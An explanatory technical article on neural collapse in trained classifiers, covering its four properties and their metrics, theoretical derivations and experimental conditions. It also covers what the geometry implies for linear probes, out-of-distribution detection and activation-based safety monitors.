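# Neural collapse and what it implies for probing, anomaly detection and safety monitoring

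## What is neural collapse, and how is it measured?

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that appears in the last layer of many neural networks trained to sort inputs into classes. When training continues well after the network classifies its training examples correctly, examples of the same class come to have nearly the same internal vector, and the vectors of different classes spread out as evenly as possible. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) described the pattern in image classifiers and split it into four properties, labelled NC1 to NC4.

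Neural collapse matters outside the theory of training because several safety tools read a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output. Some check for a hidden property of the input, and others check whether the input is unlike anything in the training data. Both depend on the information that remains in the activations, and the last layer of a fully collapsed network would retain nothing about a training example except its class.

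Neural collapse is unrelated to model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) uses "model collapse" for the decline of generative models as each new generation trains on more AI-generated data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that definitions vary, and defines it as an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would give. Unlike model collapse, which is a fault that builds up across several models, neural collapse happens within one training run, often in a network that performs well.

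### The classifier and the end of its training

A deep classifier consists of a feature map and a classifier head. The feature map h is made up of every layer before the last, and it turns an input x into a vector h(x) of p numbers, called features. The head is the final linear layer, which has one weight vector w_c and one bias b_c for each of the C classes. It gives class c the score ⟨w_c, h(x)⟩ + b_c, where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

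Training adjusts the feature map and the head together to lower a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the right class a probability near one. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, and widening the right class's lead over the other classes lowers it further. Training therefore keeps changing the features and the head even after the network classifies every training example correctly.

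Papyan and colleagues call this stretch the terminal phase of training. In practice, they date its start from 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They set the threshold below 100% because several of the datasets contain mislabelled images, which can keep a network from ever fitting every example. They also use the same number of training examples in each class, which the definitions below assume.

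### The four properties

Write μ_c for the average feature vector of the training examples of class c, and μ_G for the average over all classes. The vector that matters is the difference m_c = μ_c − μ_G, the centred class mean, or simply "class mean". Two covariance matrices then divide up the spread of the features:

- within-class covariance: Σ_W = average over all training examples of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ
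- between-class covariance: Σ_B = average over the classes of m_c m_cᵀ

Their sum is the total covariance of the features. For a classifier, Σ_B is signal and Σ_W is noise. In these terms the four properties are limits that the network approaches as training goes on:

- NC1, variability collapse: the features shrink onto their class means, so Σ_W → 0.
- NC2, convergence to a simplex: the class means approach equal length, and the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(C−1).
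- NC3, self-duality: the head's weight vectors line up with the class means, up to one overall scale. If W has the weight vectors as rows and M has the class means as columns, then W/‖W‖ − Mᵀ/‖M‖ → 0, where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
- NC4, nearest class mean: the class with the highest score is the class c whose mean μ_c lies closest to h.

NC4 follows from NC2 and NC3 with a little algebra. Suppose that each w_c is the same multiple of m_c and that the biases make the score of class c proportional to ⟨m_c, h − μ_G⟩, up to a constant. The squared distance from h to a class mean expands to

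‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2⟨m_c, h − μ_G⟩ + ‖m_c‖².

The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last if the class means have equal length. Only the middle term then differs between classes, so the class with the highest score is also the one with the nearest mean.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, regard NC1 as the weakest of the four claims and therefore the most likely to be true, and think the others aren't very meaningful unless NC1 holds. They also stress that there was little reason to expect NC1, because a network can draw the same boundaries between classes without its features collapsing.

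Hui and colleagues make explicit a distinction between collapse on the training set, which NC1 describes, and collapse on new inputs. In weak test collapse, new inputs land on one of the C points; in strong test collapse, they land on the right one. Both definitions require collapse for training sets of every size, so strong test collapse would mean that a network trained on ten images could classify new images as well as the best possible classifier, which is not credible. In their experiments, the training examples collapsed but the test examples did not. Safety tools run on new inputs, so they cannot assume the collapse seen on the training set.

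### The simplex and its cosines

The arrangement in NC2 is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF, which is a set of C vectors of equal length whose pairwise cosines all equal −1/(C−1). Starting with the C unit vectors along the axes of a C-dimensional space and subtracting their average from each one produces a simplex ETF. Every vector then has squared length (C−1)/C, and every pair has dot product −1/C. Dividing the dot product by the squared length gives the cosine −1/(C−1). Rotating or rescaling the whole set leaves it a simplex ETF.

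| Classes | Shape formed by the class means | Cosine of each pair | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | two opposite points on a line | −1 | 180° |
| 3 | equilateral triangle | −1/2 | 120° |
| 4 | regular tetrahedron | −1/3 | 109.5° |
| 1,000 | simplex in 999 dimensions | −1/999 | 90.06° |

No arrangement of C unit vectors separates its closest pair more widely than the simplex does. The squared length of the vectors' sum is C plus the sum of the cosines over all ordered pairs. This cannot be negative, so the average cosine is at least −1/(C−1). In the simplex, every pair has exactly this cosine.

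With 1,000 classes, maximally separated class means are almost exactly perpendicular. Random directions in a 2,000-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular, with cosines typically within about 0.02 of zero, so the evidence for collapse with many classes is how tightly the cosines between class means cluster.

The simplex's C vectors sum to zero and span C−1 dimensions, so the feature space must have at least C−1 dimensions. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists this condition, written as C ≤ d+1 where d is the width of the last layer, as a requirement of the classical setting, along with equal class sizes and noise-free labels. A language model that treats each token of a large vocabulary as a class can violate all three requirements.

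*Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) measures the effective rank of the class means, which is roughly the number of directions they fill. With one family of losses, their effective rank was 9.0 on CIFAR-10 and 99.0 on CIFAR-100 (sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes), matching the C−1 directions of a simplex. Networks trained by a contrastive method (which pulls examples of a class together and pushes other classes away), with a linear probe added afterwards, also reached 9.0 on CIFAR-10 but only 66.7 on CIFAR-100. Yet their within-class collapse was stronger, so tight clusters do not guarantee that the clusters are evenly arranged.

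### What centring fixes in advance

For two classes NC2 is empty. The global mean is the midpoint of μ_1 and μ_2, so

m_1 = (μ_1 − μ_2)/2 and m_2 = −(μ_1 − μ_2)/2.

With two classes, the centred means have equal length and cosine −1 whenever the two means differ, so even an untrained network satisfies NC2. If the classes have unequal sizes and μ_G is the average over examples, the cosine is still −1, but the rarer class has the longer vector. Evidence of collapse in a two-class network therefore has to come from NC1 and NC3. This limitation affects much safety work, which often uses just two classes, such as harmful and harmless requests.

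A milder version of the problem affects any number of classes. Centred class means sum to zero by construction, so

0 = ‖Σ m_c‖² = Σ ‖m_c‖² + Σ ⟨m_c, m_c′⟩,

where the last sum runs over all ordered pairs of different classes. Suppose every class mean has length r. The first sum on the right is then Cr², and the second is r² times the sum of C(C−1) cosines. For the total to vanish, the average cosine must be −Cr²/(C(C−1)r²) = −1/(C−1). That is exactly the simplex value, and the derivation used nothing about the network except that the lengths are equal.

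Abrahao (2026) proves this centring identity in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, a study of language models, and uses it to criticise his own earlier work. In a previous version, he had found an average cosine of about −0.10 among ten categories, close to the ideal of −0.111, and had taken it as a sign of a simplex. Random groupings of the same data came at least as close to that ideal.

Four vectors can have the same average pairwise cosine as a regular tetrahedron without forming one. For example, four vectors of equal length that point north, south, east and west in a plane sum to zero. Two of the six pairs have cosine −1 and four have cosine 0, so the average is −1/3, which matches the tetrahedron. But a tetrahedron isn't flat, and its vertices are equally far apart, whereas north is farther from south than from east. The standard deviation of the cosines distinguishes the two cases, since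 it is 0.47 for these vectors and 0 for a true simplex.

The objection does not apply to the founding study, because Papyan and colleagues measured the standard deviation of the cosines and their average absolute distance from −1/(C−1). Taking absolute values before averaging stops a cosine that is too low from cancelling one that is too high. Both measures reach zero only when all the cosines are equal, so they, unlike the mean, can count as evidence of a simplex.

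### Putting numbers on the four properties

The standard metric for NC1 is Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and † marks the pseudo-inverse. Σ_B usually has no ordinary inverse, because the class means differ along at most C−1 directions. Roughly, the metric divides the within-class variance along each of those directions by the between-class variance there and adds up the results. Papyan and colleagues interpret it as an inverse signal-to-noise ratio.

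The pseudo-inverse is zero in every direction along which the class means do not differ, so the standard metric leaves out any spread of the features in those directions, however large. A low value therefore does not by itself show that the features have lost all information except the class. The simpler ratio Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), which Hui and colleagues and *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) use, includes the spread in all directions. If the class means form a perfect simplex, the two metrics differ only by a factor of (C−1)/C and by the spread that the standard metric leaves out.

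In *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) measure collapse between pairs of classes instead, dividing the average within-class variance of each pair by the squared distance between the two class means. Their results were very similar to those from the original trace metric.

Researchers usually measure NC2 with the standard deviation of the lengths of the class means divided by their average length, plus the two measures of cosine spread. The review *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) combines lengths and angles into one number. It takes the matrix of all dot products between class means, scales it to norm one, and measures its distance from the matrix of a perfect simplex. The north-south-east-west cross scores 0.61 on this scale, and a tetrahedron scores 0.

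NC3 has a similar metric, the distance between the head matrix and the class-mean matrix after scaling both to norm one. A distance of zero means perfect alignment, and two unrelated matrices are about 1.41 (the square root of 2) apart. Papyan and colleagues plot the square of this distance while others report the distance itself, so values from different papers may not be directly comparable.

To measure NC4, researchers count how often the classifier head and the nearest-class-mean rule disagree. In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that the two rules agreed whenever training accuracy came near 100%, whether or not the other metrics showed any collapse. NC4 alone is therefore weak evidence of neural collapse.

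A recent set of measurements gives a feel for the sizes involved. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained plain fully connected networks with six hidden layers on four image datasets, with squared error as the loss. They measured the last hidden layer before training and again in the terminal phase:

| Dataset | NC1 before training | NC1 in terminal phase | NC2 before training | NC2 in terminal phase |
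|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.25 | 0.004 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.85 | 0.002 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 | 0.034 | 1.01 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 | 0.0013 | 1.27 | 0.19 |

NC1 fell by a factor of at least 300 on every dataset. NC2 fell by a factor of 2.6 to 6.7, to about 0.2. Most researchers would call these networks collapsed, but the table doesn't show whether their class means were still approaching a simplex or had stopped short of one.

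### When the metrics level off above zero

Neural collapse is defined as a limit in which the metrics reach zero as training time goes to infinity. Experiments run for a finite time, so Hui and colleagues claim to measure only a degree of collapse. Zhao and colleagues observe that in realistic runs, with a fixed number of epochs and a learning rate that shrinks on a schedule, the metrics typically level off at small values above zero. They conclude that no rigorous criterion exists for deciding whether collapse has occurred.

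If a curve flattens at 0.2, the network may still be approaching the simplex, but with a learning rate now too small for the movement to show. It may also have settled into a different arrangement near the simplex. Longer training can make one explanation more plausible, but a finite record can't rule out the other.

A fixed threshold doesn't solve the problem either. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* dates collapse from the first epoch in which NC1 drops below a chosen value ε. This is convenient for comparing runs, but the date depends on ε. A single threshold also doesn't suit every metric. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the lowest values of NC2 and NC3 were around 0.1, while NC1 went about ten times lower. They instead compare each metric's final value with its value at initialisation and with the lowest value that any of their runs reached.

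This ambiguity has already led to a disagreement. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan reported in 2025 that networks trained with AdamW, a widely used optimizer, show neural collapse, with NC3 values near 0.5. Zhao and colleagues reply that such values do not indicate collapse, and they support this with an extra diagnostic, NC0, which must reach zero if NC2 and NC3 hold. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.88 between the two matrices, which is strong alignment by most standards but not self-duality. It is sensible to treat each metric as a matter of degree, report its starting value too, and put little weight on the word "collapsed".

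The spread that remains can also have structure that small metrics don't reveal. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto split each class at random into two halves, computed the correlations between all pairs of units in the last hidden layer for each half, and compared the overall patterns. By the terminal phase, the difference between halves had grown to between 14 and 242 times its initial value in the same networks whose NC1 had fallen so far.

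Part of the reason may be that correlations ignore scale, so features can shrink towards a point while the small deviations that remain become less regular. Also, between 24% and 56% of the units in the layer, depending on the dataset, were silent, meaning they gave no output for any example of a given class. The rise in variability remained on three datasets after a correction for silent units, but on CIFAR-100 the correction left only 161 of 4,096 units, too few for a reliable result. The experiments covered only one type of network, and the paper does not claim that collapse causes the effect.

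### Probes, detectors and monitors

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a finished network's activations to predict some property of the input, keeping the network's weights frozen. Its prediction is ŷ = g(W_probe h_ℓ + b_probe), where h_ℓ denotes the activations at layer ℓ and g turns scores into a prediction. The classifier head does the same for the class label, but it trains together with the features. High probe accuracy shows that a linear rule can read the property from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that when accuracy is low, the information may be missing or the probe may be too simple to extract it. Probe accuracy alone does not show whether the network uses the information.

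Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph of an animal that belongs to none of the classes. A detector scores each input, for instance by its distance from the nearest class mean, and rejects inputs whose score passes a threshold.

The usual metric is FPR95, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) describes the common convention, in which normal inputs are the positives. The threshold is set so that the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. Lower is better, and an uninformative score has an FPR95 of 95%.

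Results depend heavily on the choice of out-of-distribution (OOD) test inputs. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) introduces a benchmark of OOD images found in ImageNet's validation set. The model that did best on other OOD datasets failed to flag 21.2% of the images in those datasets on average, but 65.0% of the images in the new benchmark.

Some papers reverse the convention and treat anomalies as the positives. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, sets the threshold to catch 95% of anomalies and reports the share of normal inputs that set off a false alarm. The two versions of the metric share a name, but their values can differ widely for the same detector.

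An activation monitor is a probe or score that runs on a model's activations during use to flag inputs or behaviour for review. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe monitors for requests that seek help with cyberattacks. The simplest is a linear probe, which they credit to Alain and Bengio (2016). It computes a score for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the request and averages the scores. If the average exceeds a threshold, the system can step in. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the monitor adds very little computation beyond the probe itself. Kramár and colleagues take the activations from a middle layer of the language model, whereas NC1 to NC4 describe the last layer of a classifier.

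## Why does training produce this geometry?

Training leads towards neural collapse because, under the usual loss and penalties, a simplex separates the classes with the smallest penalty. Longer features and longer weight vectors raise the correct class's score further above the others, which lowers cross-entropy, but weight decay penalizes the squared size of the weights and so discourages length. For a fixed total penalty, the collapsed arrangement gives the lowest loss. Researchers have proved that this holds exactly in a simplified model and approximately in some complete networks.

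### NC1 and NC2 imply the rest

Papyan and colleagues proved in their founding paper that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2. The simpler version of the proof uses squared error as the loss, which is the squared distance between the vector of scores and a one-hot label (1 for the right class, 0 for the others). With the features held fixed, finding the best head is a linear regression, which Webb and Lowe solved in 1990:

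W = (1/C) Mᵀ Σ_T†  and  b = (1/C)𝟏 − W μ_G.

Here M has the class means as columns, Σ_T = Σ_W + Σ_B is the total covariance, and 𝟏 is a vector of ones. The proof has three steps:

1. By NC1, Σ_W = 0, so Σ_T = Σ_B = (1/C) M Mᵀ. Substituting this gives W = Mᵀ(M Mᵀ)†, which equals M†, the pseudo-inverse of M.
2. By NC2, the columns of M form a simplex, so its C−1 nonzero singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches space along different directions) are all equal. The pseudo-inverse of such a matrix is a multiple of its transpose. Therefore W = αMᵀ for some α > 0, which is NC3.
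3. The score of class c is now α⟨m_c, h − μ_G⟩ + 1/C. Because the class means have equal length, the highest score belongs to the nearest class mean, which is NC4.

For cross-entropy, Papyan and colleagues start from a 2018 theorem by Soudry and colleagues. If the features are fixed and linearly separable, gradient descent turns the head towards the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest-norm weights that score the correct class at least 1 higher than every other class on every training example. When the features sit on a simplex, this classifier's weight vectors form the same simplex up to scale.

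Both proofs assume collapsed features, so they explain only the classifier head. Explaining NC1 and NC2 requires treating the features as variables.

### A model with free features

In a real network, the features depend on many nonlinear layers, which makes training very hard to analyse. The unconstrained features model replaces those layers with a separate feature vector for each training example, which training adjusts freely along with the head. The justification is that a large enough network can map its training examples to almost any set of points.

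Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, introduced the model with squared error and no penalties. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, analysed a version closer to ordinary training, which minimizes

(1/(Cn)) Σ_c Σ_i CE(W h_{c,i} + b, c) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖².

CE is the cross-entropy loss, h_{c,i} is the feature vector of the i-th example of class c, n is the number of examples per class, and H contains all the feature vectors. The three λs set the strength of the L2 penalties, so called because they use squared lengths.

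The penalty on H replaces weight decay on the missing layers, since small weights in those layers can produce only small features. Zhu and colleagues tested this substitution by training ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 once with the feature penalty and once with weight decay. Test accuracy was 77.92% with the penalty and 78.42% with weight decay, and both networks collapsed to a similar degree.

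### From the loss to the simplex

The derivation below leaves out the bias, which comes out equal for all classes and so does not affect predictions.

**Convexity gives NC1.** Suppose we hold the head fixed and replace the features of every example in class c with their average, h_c. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, and the scores are linear in the features, so this replacement cannot raise the average loss. The penalty on the features' squared length is strictly convex, so it falls unless the features were already identical. At the minimum, therefore, all examples of a class have the same feature vector.

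**Balance gives NC3.** The margin of class c over class c′ is ⟨w_c − w_c′, h_c⟩, and q is the average margin over all ordered pairs of different classes. The loss is at least log(1 + (C−1)e^(−q)), which follows from applying convexity again, first across the wrong classes and then across the right ones. The loss equals this bound only if every margin equals q.

A given q also requires a minimum penalty. Adding up the margins gives

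(C−1) q = Σ_c ⟨w_c − w̄, h_c⟩,

where w̄ is the average weight vector. For any vectors u and v and positive numbers a and d, expanding ‖√a u − √d v‖² ≥ 0 gives √(ad)⟨u, v⟩ ≤ (a‖u‖² + d‖v‖²)/2. Take a = λ_W and d = nλ_H, since n examples share each h_c. The total penalty is then at least (C−1)κq, where κ = √(nλ_Wλ_H). Equality requires w̄ = 0 and

h_c = √(λ_W/(nλ_H)) w_c.

Each weight vector then points the same way as its class's features, which is NC3.

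**Symmetry gives NC2.** If every margin equals q and each h_c is the same multiple of w_c, then ‖w_c‖² − ⟨w_c, w_c′⟩ is the same for every pair of classes. Swapping c and c′ leaves the dot product unchanged, so all the w_c have the same length, and every pair has the same dot product. Since the vectors also sum to zero, the cosine between any two is −1/(C−1).

A simplex meets all the conditions for equality at once, so the whole problem reduces to choosing the q that minimizes

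F(q) = log(1 + (C−1)e^(−q)) + (C−1)κq.

### Three classes, with numbers

Take C = 3, n = 100, λ_W = 0.01 and λ_H = 0.0001. Then κ = 0.01, and h_c = w_c because λ_W = nλ_H. The function to minimize is F(q) = log(1 + 2e^(−q)) + 0.02q.

| Margin q | Loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.099 | 0 | 1.099 |
| 2 | 0.240 | 0.040 | 0.280 |
| 4.585 | 0.020 | 0.092 | 0.112 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.160 | 0.161 |

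At the minimum the derivative is zero, so 2e^(−q)/(1 + 2e^(−q)) = 0.02. The left side is the total probability the network assigns to the two wrong classes. Training therefore stops at 98% confidence, where q = log 98 ≈ 4.585.

The three class means lie at 120° to one another, each at distance r from the centre. Each margin is therefore r² + r²/2 = 1.5r², which gives r ≈ 1.75. Moving the means to 0°, 90° and 180° without changing their length leaves the penalty at 0.092 but raises the loss from 0.020 to 0.062, because the two narrower gaps raise the loss more than the wider gap between the outer classes lowers it.

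A weaker penalty moves the minimum outwards. With no penalty there is no minimum, because longer vectors always lower the loss. If κ is 1/3 or more, the minimum is at q = 0 and all the features shrink to the origin.

### Can training find the minimum?

A best solution explains little unless training usually reaches it. Zhu and colleagues prove that every local minimum of this model's loss is a global minimum when the classes have equal size and the feature dimension exceeds the number of classes. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a strict saddle, meaning that the loss curves downwards in some direction. Gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes strict saddles, so it ends at a simplex. The result covers only the simplified model. In real networks the optimizer affects the outcome, and unequal class sizes distort the simplex.

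Without penalties, the squared-error model that Mixon and colleagues studied has many uncollapsed solutions with zero loss, because feature vectors can change in directions that don't affect the head's scores. They attribute collapse to starting with features and weights near zero. Early in training, one part of the features and weights grows like e^(√n t), where t is training time, while the rest stays small. In the growing part, each feature vector is proportional to its class's weight vector, and the weight vectors sum to zero.

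If training stays within this part, each squared singular value s of the head follows s′ = 2s(√n − s), so every s that starts above zero tends to √n. Equal singular values give a simplex. Mixon and colleagues proved this for the early phase and for runs that begin exactly in the collapsing part. They only observed that a whole run stays close to that part, in a simulation with three classes of three examples.

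Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, cap the average squared lengths of features and weights instead of penalizing them. They too prove that, with equal class sizes, every global minimum is a simplex, for both cross-entropy and a contrastive loss. They derive their model from a full network by assuming that weight decay on the earlier layers confines the features to roughly an ellipsoid. They acknowledge that this step is heuristic, but their result depends on it, because collapse would not occur in their model if the cap used any measure of size other than the Euclidean one.

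### Wide networks with weight decay

Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, drop the free features and study a full network trained by gradient descent with squared error. Their network ends in at least two linear layers with no nonlinearity between them. They first show that NC1 holds approximately if three conditions do:

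- The outputs nearly match the labels.
- Features and weights stay bounded.
- Consecutive linear layers are balanced, meaning that W_{ℓ+1}ᵀW_{ℓ+1} ≈ W_ℓW_ℓᵀ, where W_ℓ is the weight matrix of layer ℓ.

If the outputs match the labels, examples of the same class get nearly the same scores. Their features can therefore differ only in directions that don't affect the head's output. But because of balance, the layer before the head produces almost nothing in those directions, so the features must be nearly identical.

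Jacot and colleagues then prove that gradient descent produces all three conditions. The loss first falls quickly, and weight decay then slowly balances the linear layers. The theorem requires a small learning rate, a particular initialization, a smooth activation function, and a first layer with at least as many units as there are training examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the first layer would need at least 50,000 units, far more than usual.

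Jacot and colleagues need additional conditions to prove NC2 and NC3. The solution must be nearly optimal or remain stable at large learning rates, and the guarantee becomes tight only as the number of linear layers grows. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding linear layers improved NC2 but had little effect on NC1. Most classifiers end in a single linear layer, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

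### When depth favours fewer directions

Extra layers can also make collapse suboptimal. In *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025), Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli describe a result from their 2024 paper, *Neural collapse versus low-rank bias*. In a deep unconstrained features model, where the free features pass through several penalized layers before the output, the global minima for multi-class problems are not collapsed.

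A calculation with linear layers shows how this can happen. Suppose the matrix of scores is the product of D matrices (the features and D−1 layers), each with an L2 penalty. The smallest total penalty for a score matrix with singular values σ_1, σ_2, … is proportional to Σ σ_i^(2/D). With D = 2, this is the sum of the singular values. As D grows, σ^(2/D) approaches 1 for every nonzero σ, so the sum approaches the number of directions the scores use.

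A simplex of ten classes with a smallest margin of 5 uses nine directions, each with singular value 5. Ten class vectors spaced evenly around a circle use only two directions, but neighbours are just 36° apart, so both singular values have to be about 131 to reach the same margin.

| Matrices D | Simplex: 9 × 5^(2/D) | Circle: 2 × 131^(2/D) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 262 |
| 4 | 20.1 | 22.9 |
| 5 | 17.1 | 14.1 |

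With five matrices, the circle has the smaller penalty. It also has the lower loss, because each class is close to only two others instead of nine. The 2024 result concerns nonlinear layers, so this example illustrates the pressure towards fewer directions but does not reproduce the paper's construction.

The example is consistent with the finding by Jacot and colleagues that more linear layers improve NC2, because they use squared error and assume that the outputs nearly match one-hot labels. Those labels span all C directions, so the network cannot fit them with fewer. Under cross-entropy, the correct class only has to have the highest score, which can be achieved with fewer directions.

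### Residual networks and transformers

Residual connections remove the obstacle because a residual block computes x + g(x), so a block with zero weights passes its input on unchanged and adds no penalty. In a deep unconstrained features model with residual connections, it is optimal to form the simplex once and set the weights of the remaining layers to zero.

Súkeník and colleagues extend this to complete networks. They prove that as residual networks and transformers (the architecture behind language models) get deeper, their global minima approach those of an unconstrained features model, which are collapsed for cross-entropy and squared error. The distance from perfect collapse shrinks roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of blocks.

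A one-dimensional example shows the role of depth. A chain of L residual blocks can multiply a number by approximately e^a if each block multiplies it by 1 + a/L, because (1 + a/L)^L → e^a as L grows. Each block's weight is a/L, so the sum of the squared weights is L(a/L)² = a²/L, which goes to zero. A very deep residual network can therefore move its training examples almost anywhere with almost no penalty on its weights, as the simplified model assumes.

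The argument works as stated for blocks with one linear layer. With two linear layers per block, the factor becomes 1 + x², and reaching e^a requires weights of about √(a/L), so the sum of their squares no longer vanishes. In this case, the theorem requires the penalty on all layers but the last to weaken as depth grows. Súkeník and colleagues also give a dataset on which collapse fails if the penalty isn't weakened this way.

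In networks of 2 to 34 blocks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews, the collapse metrics generally improved with depth. This supports the theory at moderate depths, but the theorem concerns the best solutions and does not prove that training finds them. The theorem also requires identical inputs to have identical labels. This assumption suits spam detection but not training language models on raw text, where one context can have many continuations.

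### Labels and the orthogonal frame

With squared error, the geometry also depends on the label encoding and the bias penalty. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) examines the class means before the global mean is subtracted. With one-hot labels and a weak bias penalty, these means form a simplex. As the penalty grows, they move towards an orthogonal frame, a set of perpendicular vectors of equal length.

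The bias penalty affects the geometry because one-hot labels are perpendicular vectors whose average is not zero. An unpenalized bias equals this average, so the features fit only the differences between labels. If the penalty suppresses the bias, the features have to supply the average as well. With ten classes and κ = 0.01, the raw means have pairwise cosines of −0.111 as long as λ_b is at most about 0.111. At λ_b = 1, the cosines are already about −0.01.

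Subtracting the global mean turns each of these arrangements back into a simplex, so NC2 still holds. But the choice of arrangement matters for a tool that compares raw features by angle, because those angles depend on a training setting unrelated to the input.

NC3 is more fragile. Applying the same rotation to every label vector rotates the optimal head but leaves the features unchanged, so the weight vectors no longer line up with the class means. Massion and colleagues prove that, for equal class sizes, the weight vectors and class means still agree up to a rotation or reflection, whatever the labels. Variability collapse (NC1) is the most robust part of the pattern in this model. They prove it for every label encoding, since the convexity argument requires only that examples of the same class share a label.

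### Inputs, timing and test data

The unconstrained features model leaves out the inputs. Zhu and colleagues tested whether this matters by giving the CIFAR-10 images random labels. Networks wide enough to fit the labels still collapsed. This supports treating the features as free variables, but it also means a network can collapse even when its classes have nothing to do with what the images show.

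For the same reason, the model doesn't account for similarity between classes. Its solution puts cats as far from dogs as from trucks, and it can't predict how much of that similarity, if any, a real network's features keep. The theorems about complete networks do include the data, but mostly through mild conditions, such as requiring that no two training examples be identical.

Most of these results also describe an endpoint, but not how long a practical run takes to reach it. In one set-up in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, a network reached 100% training accuracy by epoch 10, but its NC1 stayed above 0.076 through 600 epochs of cross-entropy training. The study switched to squared error to reach collapse within its computing budget.

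The largest gap in the theory is that it predicts where a detector or monitor should find the training examples, but not where a new input will land, whether that input is ordinary or unlike anything in the training data. Mixon and colleagues point out that their feature map is defined only on the training set, so it cannot generalize to a test set. In a real network, many different settings of the earlier layers can send the training examples to the same simplex while treating other inputs differently. Zhu and colleagues saw this in practice when networks trained with three different optimizers all collapsed but differed markedly in test accuracy.

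## In which networks, layers and training runs does it appear?

Neural collapse appears most fully in the last layer of image classifiers trained for a long time with weight decay, on classes of equal size and without data augmentation. Under other conditions, often only some of the four properties appear. NC1 appears most consistently, and its metric can fall steeply even in runs where the class means never form a simplex and the head never aligns with them.

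### The founding study

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks on seven image datasets. The networks were VGGs, ResNets and DenseNets, three families of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. They trained every network with cross-entropy, weight decay and SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the basic optimizer) for 300 or 350 epochs, and did not augment the images with random crops, flips or other alterations.

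Papyan and colleagues tried 25 learning rates (10 on ImageNet) for each pairing of network and dataset, and kept the run with the best test accuracy at the last epoch. The published results therefore cover 21 networks, in which the collapse metrics kept falling well into the terminal phase of training.

They also reported how test accuracy changed between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch. The table gives this change in percentage points. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 is a small set of photographs in ten classes.

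| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +0.16 | +0.39 | +0.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | +0.39 | +0.35 | +0.17 |
| SVHN | +0.71 | +1.06 | +0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.80 | +0.72 | +0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.82 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| STL-10 | +2.85 | +0.25 | +3.02 |
| ImageNet | +2.86 | −0.96 | −2.66 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 networks, with a median change of 0.35 points. It fell in the other three, all on the two datasets with the most classes. On ImageNet, ResNet dropped from 65.41% to 64.45% and DenseNet from 65.04% to 62.38%.

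These gains are weak evidence that collapse itself helps. Choosing runs by their final test accuracy favours those that improved late, and the study had no comparison group that kept training without collapsing. The same problem affects the study's finding that fooling the networks took larger changes to the image at the end of the terminal phase than at its start.

### Other training choices

Data augmentation is probably the biggest difference between the founding study and ordinary practice. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* avoids augmentation on the grounds that it increases the spread within classes and suppresses NC1. Practical image classifiers often train with augmentation, so their features may be less collapsed than the founding study suggests.

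Collapse also depends on the strength of weight decay. In the same study's small fully connected networks, trained on MNIST with the Adam optimizer, all nine runs with weight decay between 0.00001 and 0.0001 reached an NC1 below 0.01. With weight decay of 0.0005, none of the three runs did, and NC1 stalled near 0.03.

The activation function, the nonlinearity applied to each unit, also affects collapse. NC1 fell below 0.01 in networks with ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with zero, but levelled off around 0.05 in those with SiLU, a smooth alternative. *The Sign Code* (2026) reports NC1 above 1 in most of its SiLU networks after 80 epochs on SVHN, though the short training may matter as much as the activation function. In the wide and deep networks, the pattern of positive and negative activations still distinguished the classes, so a network can encode class information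 well without collapsing.

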